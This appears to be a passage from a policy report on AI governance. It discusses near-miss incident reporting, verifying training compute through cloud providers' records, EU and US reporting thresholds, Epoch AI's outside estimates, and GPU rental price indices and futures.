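GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. The police tip shows why near misses matter. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control prevented the harm, and another police force may not have such a filter. The federal bill covers events in which only luck or an outsider prevented harm, but only if the harm is a serious risk to national security or public safety.

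To encourage candour, Abraham and colleagues suggest shielding firms from liability when they disclose near misses, or giving them "good faith" credits that a regulator would take into account later. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests an approach for Article 73 similar to European aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names from reports, and treats people who make honest mistakes fairly. Aviation law is encouraging evidence that a legal duty to report can coexist with leniency, though aviation regulators have far more experience than AI regulators in telling honest mistakes from negligence.

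The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would produce too many reports of little value. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If the same ratio held for AI and developers caused 100 harmful incidents a year, they would also have to file up to 30,000 near-miss reports. Reading that many at two hours each would occupy about 35 people full time. Penalties would increase the number further, because a company facing $2 million a day for an omission would report everything. A vague definition can also lead companies to report too little. When American rules left it unclear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers avoided disclosure by denying that their defects were safety defects.

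The objection is a good reason to require reports only of serious harm and clear losses of control, and to leave reporting of most near misses voluntary. Developers could also group similar incidents. The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices summarise similar malfunctions every quarter instead of filing a report on each one. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 20 visa applications would be one entry with a count of 20 and a single explanation. Officials would lose some detail, but they could ask for the transcripts behind any pattern that worried them.

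### Whether anyone could sell the reports

A collector that sold candid reports would soon stop receiving them. The likely buyers include plaintiffs' lawyers, rival developers and insurers deciding whether to raise a premium. Removing the developer's name wouldn't help much, because a detailed account of a test would often identify the company. The law generally forbids Patient Safety Organizations to disclose reports that identify a hospital, whether or not anyone pays for them.

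A collector could sell statistics instead. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports leave out the narrative and use categories broad enough to contain enough cases. Suppose a dozen developers file 240 reports in a year. Sorting them into 12 types of failure leaves an average of 20 in each. Dividing those by quarter leaves five, and dividing again among three industries leaves fewer than two, so a reader could probably guess the company. An insurer could use the broad table to see which failures are becoming more common, but not to price one developer's policy. The collector should give the table away, as with other incident data.

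If an insurer based a developer's premium on that developer's own incident reports, the developer would have a reason to understate its incidents. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer takes a better approach by considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Inspectors assign those grades, so a plant can't earn a discount simply by reporting less. With each developer's consent, AI insurers could pay an inspection body for similar grades, while the reports behind them stayed confidential.

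## Who can collect compute-use records

A large training run is harder to hide than an incident. Outsiders may never learn of an incident that a developer leaves out of its reports, but the company that supplies the computers for a training run records the hours so it can bill for them. A collector with access to both companies' records can check the developer's against the supplier's.

### Counting the same run twice

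For each token, training uses each of a model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Training N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, needs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

The supplier can reach the same figure without knowing anything about the model. If it rented out 20,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 percent of capacity, the chips performed about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold in Illinois's law and several other American proposals. A developer that reported only 9 × 10²⁴ would have to explain how the rest of the computation was used.

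Real figures agree less closely. Meta published both sets of figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The model's 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the 30.8 million chip-hours give 4.4 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent of capacity. That gap is small enough for most regulatory purposes. But Meta trained the model on its own computers, so both figures came from Meta, and comparing them is more likely to catch calculation errors than deliberate misreporting. Even a separate supplier may not be fully independent, since Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic and also own stakes in it.

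### What breaks the check

The simplest way for a customer to defeat the check is to split the work among several suppliers. If five suppliers each provided 4,000 of the 20,000 chips, each would see 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. A collector could calculate the total only if suppliers also reported smaller jobs and used the same identifier for the customer.

A supplier may also know how many hours it sold but not how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. In the example, it could then calculate only the run's maximum compute, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full capacity, which is above the American threshold.

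The developer's side of the calculation is wrong if it counts all of a model's parameters when the model uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

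Developers also keep training a model after this first stage, known as pretraining, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Another 75 days of such training on the same chips, at the same rate, would take the total past 10²⁶. An estimate based on the parameter count and the original token count would still be 4.8 × 10²⁵. The supplier's record is better in this case, provided it also covers the later training.

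### What a cloud provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose making cloud providers keep compute-use records and verify what customers report, much as banks keep records to prevent money laundering. They think providers could probably tell how much computing a customer uses and whether the customer is training a large model or running an existing one. Providers would use billing information and basic technical data about the hardware, and wouldn't have to read the customer's code or data.

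Without that access, a provider can't currently confirm what text a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, so a compute-use record can't replace an evaluation. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an unsolved problem, because a customer could disguise a training run as something else. They would apply the same duties to companies that use their own computers. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting by calling its use internal.

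### Governments as collectors

The United States briefly had a reporting duty. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. That September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters.

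President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized either proposal. Even if both had taken effect, cloud providers would have reported to the government only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers at the frontier, which would have let officials check American developers' figures too.

In the EU, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission lets developers estimate compute from either the model's architecture or chip usage, and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. Cloud providers have no matching duty, so the Commission has to request their records to check a developer's figure.

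*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry that would record each frontier model's training compute, data, parameter count and known risks. Only the government would see the entries. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it is registered, just as employers check that a new employee may legally work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register, since unregistered models would lose business customers. But the registry would depend on developers' own figures unless the law also let officials see suppliers' records.

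A bill in Congress would require data centres to report their environmental impacts rather than their compute use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), AI data centres above 50 megawatts would report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information. It could fine an operator whose report was six months late, but it would get no extra money for the work. Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill in June, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

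Energy figures would at least give an upper limit on how much computing a site could do. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 50 megawatts can power about 36,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 80 days. The 20,000 chips in the example would need only 28 megawatts, so a site that housed nothing else wouldn't have to report. A yearly energy total also wouldn't show whether the chips were used to train one large model or to answer millions of customers' questions.

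### Epoch AI's outside estimates

Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built FrontierMath, estimates training compute without legal power to demand records. Its researchers use the formulas above when a developer publishes enough detail. Otherwise they work from clues such as reported spending, chip purchases or the model's test scores. They also use satellite images and permits to estimate the size of data centres. The resulting database is free and can cover Chinese models as easily as American ones.

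The main weakness is accuracy. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it thinks the true figure is probably within a factor of about three, and uses looser labels for weaker evidence. For the example model, a factor of three gives a range from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU threshold, so the estimate would show that the model had crossed it, but not whether the model had crossed 10²⁶. Estimates have also become harder to make as developers publish less about their models, and outsiders can easily miss a model that a company uses only internally.

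### Indices of chip rental prices

Private firms also sell price indices for AI chip rentals. These don't show who used a chip or why, but they help estimate how much computing a developer's spending bought. The estimate depends partly on the index's methods. At an index price of $2.50 an hour, a developer that spent $1 billion on rentals bought 400 million chip-hours, enough for about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent of capacity. If it had privately negotiated a price of $2.00, the true figure would be 25 percent higher.

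| Index | Prices it uses | Use and access |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data (2025) | Prices from many rental platforms, adjusted for different set-ups; 3.5 million data points at launch | Daily on Bloomberg; CME Group plans futures |
| Ornn | Completed transactions only, according to the exchange operator ICE | ICE plans futures |
| Compute Desk (2026) | Verified private deals for bulk, reserved capacity | Daily on Bloomberg and Refinitiv; futures began trading on a Cyprus-regulated venue in December |
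| SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* | Prices collected from the market, plus a survey for Nvidia's H100 chip | Free hourly index; institutions can buy the data behind it |

Some of these firms have interests in the market they measure. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, as CME Group disclosed. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find computers to rent, and it says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it checks its index of longer contracts against deals it is arranging. Arranging these deals gives it unusually good information, but also a possible stake in the price.

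A provider could also try to move an index by changing its advertised price. A draft in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) would limit this but not prevent it. The index would average list prices from 15 smaller cloud companies and leave out the largest ones. It would cap each company's weight at 25 percent and drop any company whose average price moves by more than 33 percent between calculations. A company at the cap could still raise its price by 30 percent and move the index by about 7.5 percent. The firm wrote the draft for internal discussion and had not approved it.

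Futures let a developer lock in a price before it needs the computers. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month. A non-member would pay $5.50 to trade a contract and $1.35 to settle it. Renting the 33.6 million chip-hours in the example would cost $84 million at $2.50 an hour. Covering them with futures would take about 46,000 contracts and cost roughly $315,000 in exchange fees.

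CME Group planned to start trading compute derivatives on 5 October but didn't have regulatory approval in time. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading would begin no earlier than early 2027. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC worried that private deals account for most of the market's value and that a few suppliers may have a lot of power over prices. It asked whether it should allow a contract that depends on data it may be unable to observe or verify. A public collector with access to invoices could remove much of that worry by publishing a verified average price, as FINRA publishes bond prices.

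### Comparing the collectors

| Source | Coverage | Accuracy | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' notices to the EU | Models on the EU market above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within 30 percent, if the developer is honest | Low, since developers have the figures | The Commission holds the details |
| Cloud providers' reports to a government | Rented computers; others only if the law includes them | Exact for chip-hours, less so for FLOP | Low for billing data, higher for identifying the type of work | Sensitive, because the reports name customers |
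| Proposed environmental reports | Sites above 50 megawatts | Good for energy, poor for computing | Operators pay; no new money for the agency | Mostly public |
| Epoch AI's estimates | Known models in any country | Within a factor of about three at best | Free to users; mainly donors pay | Needs no confidential records |
| Rental price indices | Parts of the rental market | Depends on access to private deals | Some figures free, detailed data for sale | Hides individual deals |

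Only the reports in the second row can identify an unknown customer with a large training run. Government has by far the best case for this narrow job, because only it can compel those reports. It could still hire a private contractor to run the database.

### Secrecy and published totals

A customer's compute-use record could reveal its release plans and how efficiently it trains its models, and could weaken its position when it negotiates for more chips. The danger is greater for a defence ministry. A sudden rise in its computing use at one site might show that an operation was under way, and an enemy who learned the location would know what to attack or break into.

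Kolt and colleagues would therefore send details of training runs only to government, but share safety findings with other developers and outside experts. They also suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of information, which would limit the damage from a single leak.

Even a published total can reveal roughly how much compute a single company supplies. Suppose three cloud providers supply 60, 30 and 10 million chip-hours in a region, and the collector publishes the total of 100 million. The second provider can subtract its own 30 million and learn that the largest supplies at most 70 million, within 17 percent of the true figure. The collector should combine regions or industries until no single company dominates a total.

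A statistics office may be the best publisher of compute-use data. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer surveys. A statistics office could publish quarterly chip-hours by industry, split between training models and running them. It could also publish how many training runs passed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, after a delay long enough to hide companies' release plans. Insurers would still need task counts to calculate failure rates.

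### Whether training compute still measures risk

Training compute is becoming an even less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model from earlier that year, because it relied more on improvements after pretraining. Developers are also finding more efficient methods, and in 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models.

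Hadfield's proposal partly avoids this problem because it uses its threshold to identify models larger than any that officials have seen, so that they know which developers to question, and not to mark where danger begins. That is a sensible use of the compute figure, but an insurer that charged twice as much to cover a model because it took twice as much compute to train would be making a much weaker inference.

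The computing that a company uses to run its models may soon be more informative than the computing it uses to train them. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Even at 10 percent of capacity, the example's 20,000 chips could produce 2.5 million tokens a second, enough for 50,000 AI agents working at 50 tokens a second each. A regulator worried about automated cyberattacks or automated AI research would want to know about those agents, but a record that covered only training would omit them. A new reporting law should therefore cover all large-scale computing use.

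### Testing the outside estimates

The EU could test fairly cheaply whether it needs more than Epoch AI's compute estimates. Epoch AI would give the Commission a compute range for each of, say, 20 models, and the Commission would compare the ranges with the developers' confidential notices. If Epoch AI were 90 percent confident in each range, about 18 of the 20 should contain the notified figure. The Commission could publish how many did without revealing any model's compute.

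The Commission should also count how many models Epoch AI put on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and how many it missed. Those mistakes matter more than the average error because they determine which companies a regulator overlooks. Since developers' notices may also be wrong, the Commission should check a random sample of them against suppliers' bills.

A good score would cover only the models that developers had disclosed to somebody. To look for undisclosed models, the Commission could take the total chip-hours that suppliers billed and subtract those used for known models and ordinary customer work. Failed runs and small experiments would account for some of the difference, but 34 million unexplained chip-hours with one customer would be enough to train another model like the one in the example.
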